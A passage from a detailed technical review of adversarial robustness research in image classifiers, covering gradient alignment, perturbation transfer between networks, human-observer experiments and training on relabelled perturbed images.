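Each term on the right is a direction in which images of some class become more probable, so it runs along the surface. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the background contributes equally to each class's term, and these contributions cancel because the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to one. The remaining gradient is confined to the parts of the image that carry information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues call these parts the signal and hypothesise that people find a gradient recognisable exactly when it is confined to the signal.

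The last step explains why ordinary robust training would bring a network closer to this ideal, even though it penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, because they distinguish one class from another, but responding to off-manifold changes does not help it fit the training images. A penalty on all sensitivity can therefore remove the off-manifold part with little harm to the classifier, while removing the rest makes it worse. Srinivas and colleagues make this argument but say they have no rigorous proof.

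They tested the account on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, randomised smoothing or a penalty on the size of the gradient. To estimate the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. All three methods produced the same sequence of regimes as robustness increased:

- Under weak robustness, the networks are accurate but sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients look noisy.
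- Under Bayes-aligned robustness, sensitivity to off-manifold noise has fallen below sensitivity to noise along the surface, which has barely changed. Accuracy is still good and the gradients most resemble the score.
- Under excessive robustness, the networks also stop responding to changes along the surface. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less recognisable.

The order of these changes is what the account predicts. However, the comparison between the two kinds of noise is an easier test than it seems. Only 128 of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image run along the estimated surface, so a random gradient would have about 4% of its squared length there and would respond equally to both kinds of noise at equal size. Suppose the share rises to 10%. The average squared response to noise along the surface is then

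$$\frac{0.10/128}{0.90/2944} \approx 2.6$$

times the response to off-manifold noise, even though 90% of the gradient still points off the surface. A network can therefore count as relatively robust off the manifold while most of its gradient remains there. The similarity to the score is better evidence that the gradients are recognisable.

A second experiment tested whether robust networks ignore irrelevant parts of an image. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, above or below the digit, so that it carried no information about the class. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network. Srinivas and colleagues point out that ImageNet may not allow such a clear separation. Its classes are many and varied, and the background often helps to identify them,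 so even an ideal classifier's gradient would not be limited to the object.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, does the reverse also hold? Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images only, with an extra term in the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is small when the gradient of the classifier's output $f_t$ for each class points in a chosen direction $g(x,t)$. The simplest choice was $g(x,t) = r_t - x$, the direction from the current image to a representative $r_t$ of class $t$, such as an arbitrary training image or the average of the class. A more principled choice was a diffusion model's score for class $t$ minus its unconditional score, which estimates the ideal classifier's gradient.

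The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean images | L2 attack, size 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
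| Adversarial training, L2 radius 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity radius 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The networks gained much of the robustness that adversarial training provides, even though they were trained without perturbed images. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks more robust. The gain depended on the architecture. On a transformer, class averages gave only 13.73% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with 61.02% for diffusion scores and 42.99% for L2 adversarial training.

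These results show that the two properties tend to occur together, but not that recognisability causes the robustness. The score function $f_t(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-r_t\|_2^2$, for example, has gradient exactly $r_t - x$. It assigns an image to the class with the nearest representative, and its gradient changes slowly and evenly across pixel space. A network that satisfies the extra term perfectly could behave much like this, so the term may reward smoothness as well as recognisable gradients. Repeating the experiment with equally smooth directions that people don't recognise would separate the effect of smoothness from that of recognisability.

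### Alignment and transfer at the same radii

The table sets the evidence on alignment against the transfer sweeps described earlier.

| Dataset | Alignment | Transfer to standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Visible structure at an L2 radius of 0.05. Similarity to the score rises with robustness, with no reported decline | Peaks at an L2 radius of about 0.1 for convolutional targets and at a larger one for transformers |
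| CIFAR-10 | Visible at an L-infinity radius of 1/255. Similarity to the score peaks at an intermediate radius | Peaks at an L2 radius of about 1/16 |

On ImageNet, gradients appear to start aligning as transfer rises, since they have visible structure at half the radius where transfer to convolutional targets peaks. But many other properties also change over this range, so this is weak evidence that alignment causes the rise in transfer.

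The fall in transfer is the bigger problem for this explanation. Srinivas and colleagues measured ImageNet alignment on ResNet-18 networks from a set released by Salman and colleagues, which includes radii up to 5. Similarity to the score increased with robustness, so the most aligned networks probably have radii well above 0.1. But transfer to convolutional targets was already falling between radii of 0.1 and 1, where it should have risen if better alignment always meant better transfer.

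Alignment did eventually decline on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide, so both curves have a peak there. Srinivas and colleagues show the peaks only in plots, which makes a precise comparison with transfer difficult. The CIFAR-10 results of Aggarwal and colleagues don't allow a precise comparison either. Their smallest L∞ radius, 1/255, allows an L2 norm of up to 0.22, about 3.5 times the L2 radius of 1/16 at which transfer peaked. Because the two norms allow different perturbations, it is unclear whether training at their radius is more or less demanding than training at an L2 radius of 1/16.

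Transfer also does not require recognisable gradients. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 transferred well to DenseNet121, although standard gradients look like noise to people. A model by Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. It has 10,000 features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean $0.03y$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each feature alone gives the right label only 51% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Shifting every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the sign of that mean, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. Any standard classifier trained on such data will rely on these features, so the perturbation transfers. If a random half of the features had the opposite sign, the perturbation would look like noise and transfer just as well.

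The off-manifold account suggests a more limited role for alignment. For a random direction on CIFAR-10, 4% of the squared length lies along the surface of natural images. If the same is true of a standard target's gradient, then to first order, a perturbation confined to the surface can raise the target's loss at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 20\%$ as much as a direct attack of the same size. A large attack budget can make up for this, but a small one may not, which fits the earlier finding that robust surrogates lose their advantage against standard targets as the budget shrinks. A robust target should have more of its gradient along the surface, so an aligned perturbation should affect it more. Consistent with this, transfer to strongly robust targets keeps rising with the surrogate's radius. Alignment therefore explains transfer to robust targets better than it explains the peak for standard ones.

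A direct test would measure alignment and transfer on the same networks. Srinivas and colleagues measured only alignment and Springer and colleagues measured only transfer, both on ResNet-50 networks from the same release. Computing the gradients' similarity to the score for the ten surrogates in the 2021 sweep would show whether the alignment and transfer curves separate, and at what radius. The networks of Ganz and colleagues would also be useful surrogates, because varying $\lambda$ changes their alignment without adversarial training.

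### The semantic explanation of 2025

*Defense That Attacks* revives the idea that robust surrogates transfer well because they attack meaningful features. Its evidence comes from integrated gradients, which its attack also uses. To estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, the method multiplies the average gradient over $s$ brightness levels by the pixel's value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{s}x\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

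For a photograph of an ostrich, the map of a robust DenseNet121 highlights the head, body and legs. The map of the standard version emphasises feather texture and patches of background. The researchers infer that robust networks rely on visual concepts that many networks share, while standard networks rely on local details more specific to each model.

One photograph and a few related networks can illustrate this idea but can't establish it. The formula also multiplies by the pixel values, so some of the bird's outline in any such map comes from the photograph itself. Comparing the two maps is more informative because both contain the same factor. But the maps show only where a network is sensitive. For a perturbation to transfer, the two networks must also respond to the same change at that location.

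The explanation does not easily fit some of the study's results. Standard DenseNet121 transferred to standard DenseNet201 better than the robust version did. The researchers attribute this to similar feature extractors and point to the overlap in the two networks' maps. They also say that the standard EfficientNet-B0 is a good surrogate because its attributions are unusually spread out. Both accounts are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the success rates, and they give no measure of how semantic or spread out a map is that could predict transfer in advance. All the robust networks had the same training radius, 2/255, so the study cannot show whether attributions change as transfer rises and falls with the radius. Taken alone, the explanation predicts that more semantic surrogates always transfer better, which conflicts with the fall in transfer at large radii unless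 attributions also become less semantic there.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran a larger test of the related claim that robust training shifts a network's attention to the object. They used ResNet-50 networks to estimate a box around the bird in photographs from a standard collection, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. A standard network was correct on 60.4% of images, while the robust networks were correct on 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%, in order of increasing training radius. In this test, focus on the object rises and then falls, much like transfer. This suggests that where a gradient is concentrated may follow the transfer curve more closely than the gradient's recognisability does, but the result covers only three radii and one kind of object, and the study did not measure transfer between networks.

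## Experiments with human observers

Most of the evidence that robust networks have recognisable gradients comes from researchers inspecting their own images. A stricter test treats people as another target for transfer. Researchers compute a perturbation on a network, show the perturbed image to people who had no part in making it, and count how often they report a different class. If robust surrogates rely on features that people also use, their perturbations should change these reports more often than perturbations from standard surrogates do.

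### Perturbations from robust surrogates

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this test with four ResNet-50 surrogates, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. They perturbed photographs from nine broad animal classes, either away from the true class or towards one of the other eight. Online, they recruited 119 people, who saw images for 200 milliseconds each and then chose one of nine labels.

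Perturbations of L2 norm 30 from the surrogate of radius 3 stopped people from reporting the original class about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Perturbations from the standard surrogate had very little effect in the untargeted test and none in the targeted one. Blending in a photograph of the target class, up to the same norm, did not work either.

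The 60% targeted result is more informative than the untargeted one. Someone who guesses among nine labels is wrong 89% of the time, so the untargeted result could simply mean that the perturbation made the animal unrecognisable. Making it unrecognisable would not lead people to a class chosen in advance.

A perturbation with a norm of 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 20/255, slightly more than the 16/255 budget common in transfer attacks. When a target model predicts the attacker's class at such sizes, people may sometimes see that class too, but benchmarks still count the prediction as a model failure. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) raises this problem at only 8/255. Some attacks on a robust ensemble also changed what people saw, and both the ensemble and human observers overwhelmingly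 classified one perturbed image of a house as a road.

The surrogate's training radius made a large difference. Gaziv and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be before people chose the target class more than 10% of the time. The surrogate trained at radius 3 needed the smallest perturbations, and the one trained at radius 10 needed slightly larger ones. The radius 1 surrogate needed larger perturbations than simple blending did, and the standard surrogate never reached the threshold. Untargeted perturbations of a given size also had less effect when they came from the radius 10 surrogate than from the radius 3 surrogate. Because the study tested only four radii, the best value could lie anywhere between 1 and 10.

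People respond more like strongly robust networks than like standard ones. In the 2021 ImageNet sweep, transfer to standard convolutional networks peaked with surrogates of radius about 0.1 and was well below that peak by radius 3. The effect on people was weak at radius 1 and strongest at radius 3. If human-recognisable features caused the rise in transfer between networks, the surrogates that transfer best to standard networks should also affect people. The surrogate of radius 1 barely did, but Gaziv and colleagues did not test a radius of 0.1, and their attack differed from the one in the sweep.

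People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as a separately trained robust ResNet-50 (radius 3) did to be disrupted to the same degree. The gap between people and robust networks may be larger for other kinds of robust training, since perturbations generated from surrogates trained with L-infinity perturbations had a significantly weaker targeted effect on people than those from surrogates trained with L2 perturbations.

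*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a follow-up, extends the method to networks that predict activity in brain regions. When the predicted region was the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, perturbations computed on robust versions of the networks made images look either more or less face-like. Perturbations from standard versions looked like noise. The researchers intend to use these images in later experiments with people, because the current results show what the networks predict and not yet how brains respond.

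### Small biases from standard surrogates

Perturbations from standard networks can influence people too, but detecting the effect takes a more sensitive experiment. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed each perturbation on ten standard networks together, some with an added layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. In the main test, no pixel value changed by more than 32/255. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns to interrupt visual processing, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

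People made more errors on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has nearly the same statistics but no longer lines up with the photograph, so a general loss of image quality cannot easily explain the difference. In another condition, which allowed slightly larger changes of up to 40/255, neither of the two answers offered was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance, which suggests that the perturbation carried some information about that class.

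Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give an effect size for what appears to be the same experiment. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). They point out that a perturbation of this size can hide details of the object, and that the flipped version may hide different ones. With unlimited viewing time, a separate group still made errors on 13.5% of perturbed cat and dog images, compared with 8.9% of controls.

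Their later experiments avoid this problem. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In the most carefully controlled experiment, one image was perturbed towards a class such as cat and the other towards a different wrong class, and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. In other blocks, they judged the same pair for the other class, so a general preference for one image could not produce the result. Across perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, participants agreed with the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

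The table compares the main results.

| Surrogate | Viewing time | Perturbation size | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 of radius 3 | 200 ms | L2 norm 30 | One of nine classes | Target class chosen about 60% of the time (chance 11%) |
| One standard ResNet-50 | 200 ms | L2 norm 30 | One of nine classes | No targeted effect |
| Ten standard networks | 63–71 ms, then masking patterns | 32/255 | One of two classes | 4–9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
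| Several standard networks | Unlimited | 2/255 | One of two images | Expected image chosen 52% of the time (chance 50%) |

In the last of these tests, a separate neural network made the expected choice 85.3% of the time, so the perturbations transferred well between networks but barely influenced people. A bias of two points is evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same information as the networks, but not that they see a cat. When people classified single perturbed images, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

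The choice of task can also create apparent agreement. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people reliably guessed which labels networks had given to a wide range of adversarial images, including some that resembled television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this kind of agreement is weak and varies greatly between people and images. Participants could often make an educated guess from a superficial cue such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. Comparing two versions of the same photograph removes many of these cues.

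### Averages of many perturbations

The small bias suggests that a perturbation can look like noise and still contain a little content that people recognise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to recover this content by averaging perturbations. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten copies with different slight noise, computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 results.

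The averaged perturbations, scaled up for viewing, often showed the outline of the photographed object. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The experiment did not test people on perturbations from a single network. Instead, a VGG-16 network classified both kinds and was correct on 5.5% of the single-network perturbations and 56.0% of the averaged ones.

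A simple calculation shows how averaging can uncover content too faint to see. Suppose 1% of each perturbation's squared length comes from a part that all networks share, and the rest is unrelated between networks. Averaging over 270 networks keeps the shared part and divides the squared length of the rest by 270. The shared part then makes up

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99/270} \approx 73\%$$

of the average's squared length. Real networks are not fully independent, so some of what survives averaging may be common only to related designs. But the calculation explains why a noisy appearance is poor evidence that a perturbation contains nothing recognisable.

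The averaged perturbations also transferred well. At a size of about 5/255, they cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 cut it only to 63.3%, even though that ResNet-50 was one of the four. Menn and colleagues propose that perturbations transfer because they alter features that both people and many networks use.

Their experiments do not isolate that cause. Averaging strengthens everything the networks' perturbations share, whether or not people can recognise it. The outlines were mostly inverted copies of the object already in the photograph, which reduce its contrast. This shows that perturbations from different networks weaken the image in the same places, but a recognisable outline could still contain fine detail that means nothing to a person. Restricting the perturbation to the object left the test networks with 32.2%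 to 37.0% accuracy, compared with 60.6% to 69.0% when it covered only the background. This confirms that the object's location matters, but it does not separate recognisable features from unrecognisable ones at that location.

Targeted attacks provide less support. In examples with similar classes, the averages added features of the target class, such as a larger, redder crest when the attack turned a hen into a cock. When the classes were very different, such as a car and a snake, the networks' changes tended to cancel out. Springer and colleagues assigned target classes at random, so most of their pairs were presumably dissimilar, yet targeted perturbations from slightly robust surrogates still transferred well.

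### Model metamers

Another experiment tested whether people recognise an image that a network treats as the same as a natural photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and changed it until one stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to the photograph. They call the result a model metamer. The procedure resembles image inversion, but here people judged the images by assigning each to one of 16 classes.

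Metamers from early stages look much like the original photograph. For standard networks, people's ability to recognise metamers fell steadily at later stages and ended near chance, although the networks still assigned them to the right class. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers significantly more recognisable for every version tested, but never as recognisable as natural photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have the same effect. Smoothness alone did not account for the benefit either. When the researchers favoured smooth images while making metamers from a standard network, people recognised them more often, but still less often than metamers from an adversarially trained network.

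More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust vision models, robustness and metamer recognisability correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained models scored higher than the others on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve human recognition of metamers in some way that a robustness score does not measure.

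Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 and did better with those from robust versions. Across 219 stages of the vision models, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some invariances specific to a single network.

This is the closest link between human recognition and agreement among machines, but part of the correlation is expected. Early-stage metamers are nearly copies of photographs, so people and networks both recognise them, and both do worse on metamers from later stages. Comparing metamers from the same stage of different models would be a harder test. Metamers also contain changes that a network ignores, whereas attacks make changes that it responds to, so a network could share its invariances with people and still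 have sensitivities that people lack.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found that the benefit of robust training also depends on how images are changed. They searched for images that kept a class's score high while differing as much as possible from a reference image, either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. Twenty-five people then classified the images. When the search changed pixels, images from a ResNet-50 robustly trained at radius 3 were more recognisable than those from a standard ResNet-50. When it changed activations in deep layers, the robust network's images became less recognisable and the standard network's became more recognisable, which narrowed the gap.

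### Where people and robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust networks in pairs, using an image generator to make 1,008 images that the two networks in a pair assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to test it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

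The chance-level average follows from the design. When two networks always give opposite answers, their rates of agreement with people add up to 100%, so the four networks had to average about 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

Results from 17 other robust networks are more informative, because the researchers did not use those networks to make or select the pictures. On these pictures, the networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, about as often as they agreed with one another (67.2%). Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree measurably more often with people. Because the pictures came from a search for disagreement, these figures probably understate agreement on ordinary photographs. The study included no standard networks, so it does not show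 whether robust training improved agreement.

These results are compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. A perturbation can lead people and a network towards the same class even if their class boundaries differ, as long as both respond to some of the same features.

### The link to transfer between machines

Human experiments can show that a perturbation contains something people recognise. To show that this content also fools other networks, researchers would need to measure both effects on the same images, as Veerabadran and colleagues did in their experiments with pairs of images. Images that biased people more also tended to bias a separate network more, but the correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. The true relation may be stronger, because noise in the responses to individual images lowers these correlations. Even a strong relation could arise because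 some photographs are easier to alter in ways that affect both people and networks.

A better test would be to show people the images made with each surrogate in the 2021 ImageNet sweep and compare their answers with the success rates against standard networks. If the images from the surrogate of radius 0.1 fool the networks but leave people's answers unchanged, features that people readily recognise cannot explain the peak. If people choose the target class, the next step would be to remove the recognisable part of the perturbation, keep its size the same, and measure how much transfer remains.

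## Training models on adversarial perturbations

A perturbation that transfers between two networks may carry real information about the classes, or it may be meaningless noise that happens to disrupt both. To find out which, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images in which little except the perturbation agreed with the label, then measured how well these networks classified ordinary photographs. The results are the main evidence that standard networks use non-robust features that do predict the class. Later experiments examined what these features are and whether networks trained in other ways learn them too.

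### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate. For each training image, they picked a target class, computed a small perturbation that made the surrogate predict it, and changed the image's label to match. For example, if the surrogate classified a perturbed photograph of a dog as a cat, they labelled it a cat, although a person would still see a dog. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

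One version used target classes drawn at random. The other used a fixed permutation that moved every class to the next one, so all perturbed images of class 3 received label 4.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

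Nearly all the labels in the two new sets look wrong to a person, yet the networks trained on them did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. The network trained on random labels also scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, and the one trained on permuted labels scored 44%.

The two linear features from earlier sections, one brittle and one coarse, show why permuted labels are the harder test. Both have usefulness 0.5, but the brittle feature's weight vector has length 1 and the coarse feature's has length 0.1. With two classes, permuting the labels swaps them. A standard surrogate adds the features, so a perturbation of norm 1 shifts the brittle feature by about 1 towards the new label and the coarse one by only 0.01. A robust surrogate uses the coarse feature alone, so a perturbation of the same norm shifts it by 0.1. The table gives the resulting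 correlation of each feature with the new labels.

| Surrogate and labels | Brittle feature | Coarse feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, random labels | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Standard, permuted labels | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| Robust, random labels | 0 | 0.10 |
| Robust, permuted labels | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The new network learns to use a negatively correlated feature backwards, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. With permuted labels and a standard surrogate, the coarse feature hurts the network almost as much as the brittle one helps it. A network that gave both features these weights would do little better than chance on clean images, even though it learned a useful brittle feature. The 43.7% in the experiment therefore probably understates how much a network can learn from brittle features.

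Ilyas and colleagues also built both CIFAR-10 sets with a robust surrogate of radius 0.5. Networks trained on the random-label set classified 25.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 5.8% for those trained on the permuted-label set. The permuted-label network gave the permuted label for 65.5% of test images, so it had mostly learned from the visible object. The figure was 16.2% with the standard surrogate. However, the perturbations were no larger than the robust surrogate's training radius, so most presumably failed to change its prediction. Networks might learn much more from larger perturbations made with a robust surrogate.

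The result with permuted labels also rules out the possibility, raised earlier, that every useful brittle feature is a robust feature combined with a useless brittle one. In that case, an attack would flip only the useless part. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a network trained on permuted labels would link the robust part to the wrong class and do badly on clean images. The network did well, so at least some brittle features must be useful on their own.

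Later experiments reproduced the effect, but its size varies a lot. Springer and colleagues, who also used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, got 46.8% with random labels and only 21.9% with permuted ones.

### Robust feature leakage

In the random-label version of the example above, the coarse feature correlates slightly with the new label, at 0.01, because the attack shifts the feature toward that label and nothing offsets the shift. This is a weakness because a new network could learn this slight correlation and classify clean images correctly using a robust feature.

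*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a classifier can learn from such a signal by training a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only the ten linear features of a robust classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images after training on random labels, but only 6.81% after training on permuted ones. Robust features therefore leak when the labels are random, but are misleading when the labels are permuted, as intended.

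Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Measured from the 10% expected by chance, leakage would account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. The share could be higher, since the robust features of a deep network might leak more than linear ones. It could also be lower, because Goh certified the features as robust to perturbations of norm 0.25, while the training images had perturbations of up to 0.5, which some of those features may not survive. These problems don't affect the permuted-label result, and Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that result.

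### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

If perturbations transfer because networks learn the same brittle features, an architecture that learns more from a surrogate's perturbations should also be easier to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the permuted-label images from their ResNet-50 and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of each architecture. Architectures that learned more were fooled more often, in both untargeted and targeted attacks.

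The evidence for this is a plot of five points with no correlation coefficient. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The architectures also differ in how closely they resemble ResNet-50, and a close resemblance might make an architecture both a better learner and an easier target for reasons unrelated to brittle features in the data.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered the perturbations instead of the architecture. The experiment used a ResNet-18 surrogate $f$ and ten more ResNet-18 networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained from different random starting weights. For an image of class $y$ and a target class $t$, the attack minimises

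$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

The first term pushes the surrogate towards predicting the target class, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class. Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a freshly trained ResNet-18 and then used them in the permuted-label experiment on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table describe the network trained on the perturbed images.

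| Perturbation | Fools the surrogate | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary attack, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

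A perturbation can thus fool one network almost every time without transferring to others or helping a model trained on it classify clean images. Nakkiran calls such perturbations "bugs", meaning quirks of one classifier that don't reflect the data, and concludes that standard attacks mostly find features, although bugs are plentiful too. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never denied that such bugs exist. They add that the result strengthens the evidence linking learning and transfer, because the perturbations lost both properties together, in line with the trend across the five architectures.

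The method partly creates the link being tested. To keep ten networks on the true class, the attack probably adds brittle features of that class and avoids those of the target class. These features appear with the wrong label in the relabelled set, so the new network learns to misread them. This could lower its accuracy on true labels even if the perturbation also contained something useful. A cleaner test would use perturbations that fool the surrogate and leave other networks' outputs unchanged.

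Nakkiran also built a dataset in which every reasonable feature is robust. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply between neighbouring images.

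A slightly robust surrogate may have lost bugs of this kind. If so, perturbations from a surrogate of radius 1/16 should be more useful as training data than those from a standard surrogate, as well as transferring better. The relabelling experiments don't test this, because Ilyas and colleagues used only a standard surrogate and one of radius 0.5, eight times the radius at which transfer peaked on CIFAR-10.

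### Learning from labels alone

Adversarial perturbations may not be necessary for a model to learn from mislabelled images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. Wallace then labelled the training images with the network's predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 unmodified images with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

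In another variant, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of the digits correctly. Wallace concludes that all these experiments are forms of distillation, in which a new model partly copies an old one by learning from its outputs. On this view, mislabelled adversarial images are another way for information about the surrogate to enter a training set.

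Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but argue that it is compatible with their own. Suppose a half-trained network labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on that label can learn that green suggests "frog", which is true often enough to improve its accuracy on test images. Learning a pattern unrelated to the true classes would not improve it. They also cite Nakkiran's perturbations. The labels on these images match the surrogate's predictions as well as those from an ordinary attack do, but new networks trained on them learn almost nothing about the true classes.

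The reply seems right, since accuracy on new photographs has to come from something predictive. But the distillation view weakens the inference that high accuracy after relabelling comes from brittle features. The accuracy shows that the surrogate's errors carry predictive information, and robust features, such as a green background, can carry it too. Attributing the accuracy to brittle features requires a control in which robust features lead to wrong predictions, as they do when labels are permuted.

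### Fragments of patterns or separate artefacts

None of this shows what the useful brittle features respond to. They might respond to artefacts, meaning statistical regularities in a dataset that have nothing to do with the objects people see. In their February 2021 paper, Springer and colleagues argue instead that many respond to fragments of recognisable patterns and are therefore "entangled" with robust features.

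To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images, which should have taught the networks only brittle features. They then tested the networks on images in which only robust features should predict the label. They made each test image by inverting a test photograph through a robust network, starting from a randomly chosen image, and gave the result the photograph's label. If brittle features respond only to unrelated artefacts, the networks should do no better than guessing. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%.

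| Test images | Standard network | Robust network (radius 1/2) | Network trained on random labels | Network trained on permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1% | 86.5% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Inverted through a standard network | 58.3% | 9.93% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Inverted through a network of radius 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Inverted through a network of radius 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
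| Inverted through a network of radius 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Inverted through a network of radius 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 13.2% |

The random-label network scored 21% to 23% on images inverted through robust networks, well above chance. But Goh's linear classifier reached a similar level on clean images using leaked robust features alone, so leakage could explain the whole margin above chance. The claim therefore depends on the permuted-label network, which scored only 1 to 4 percentage points above chance.

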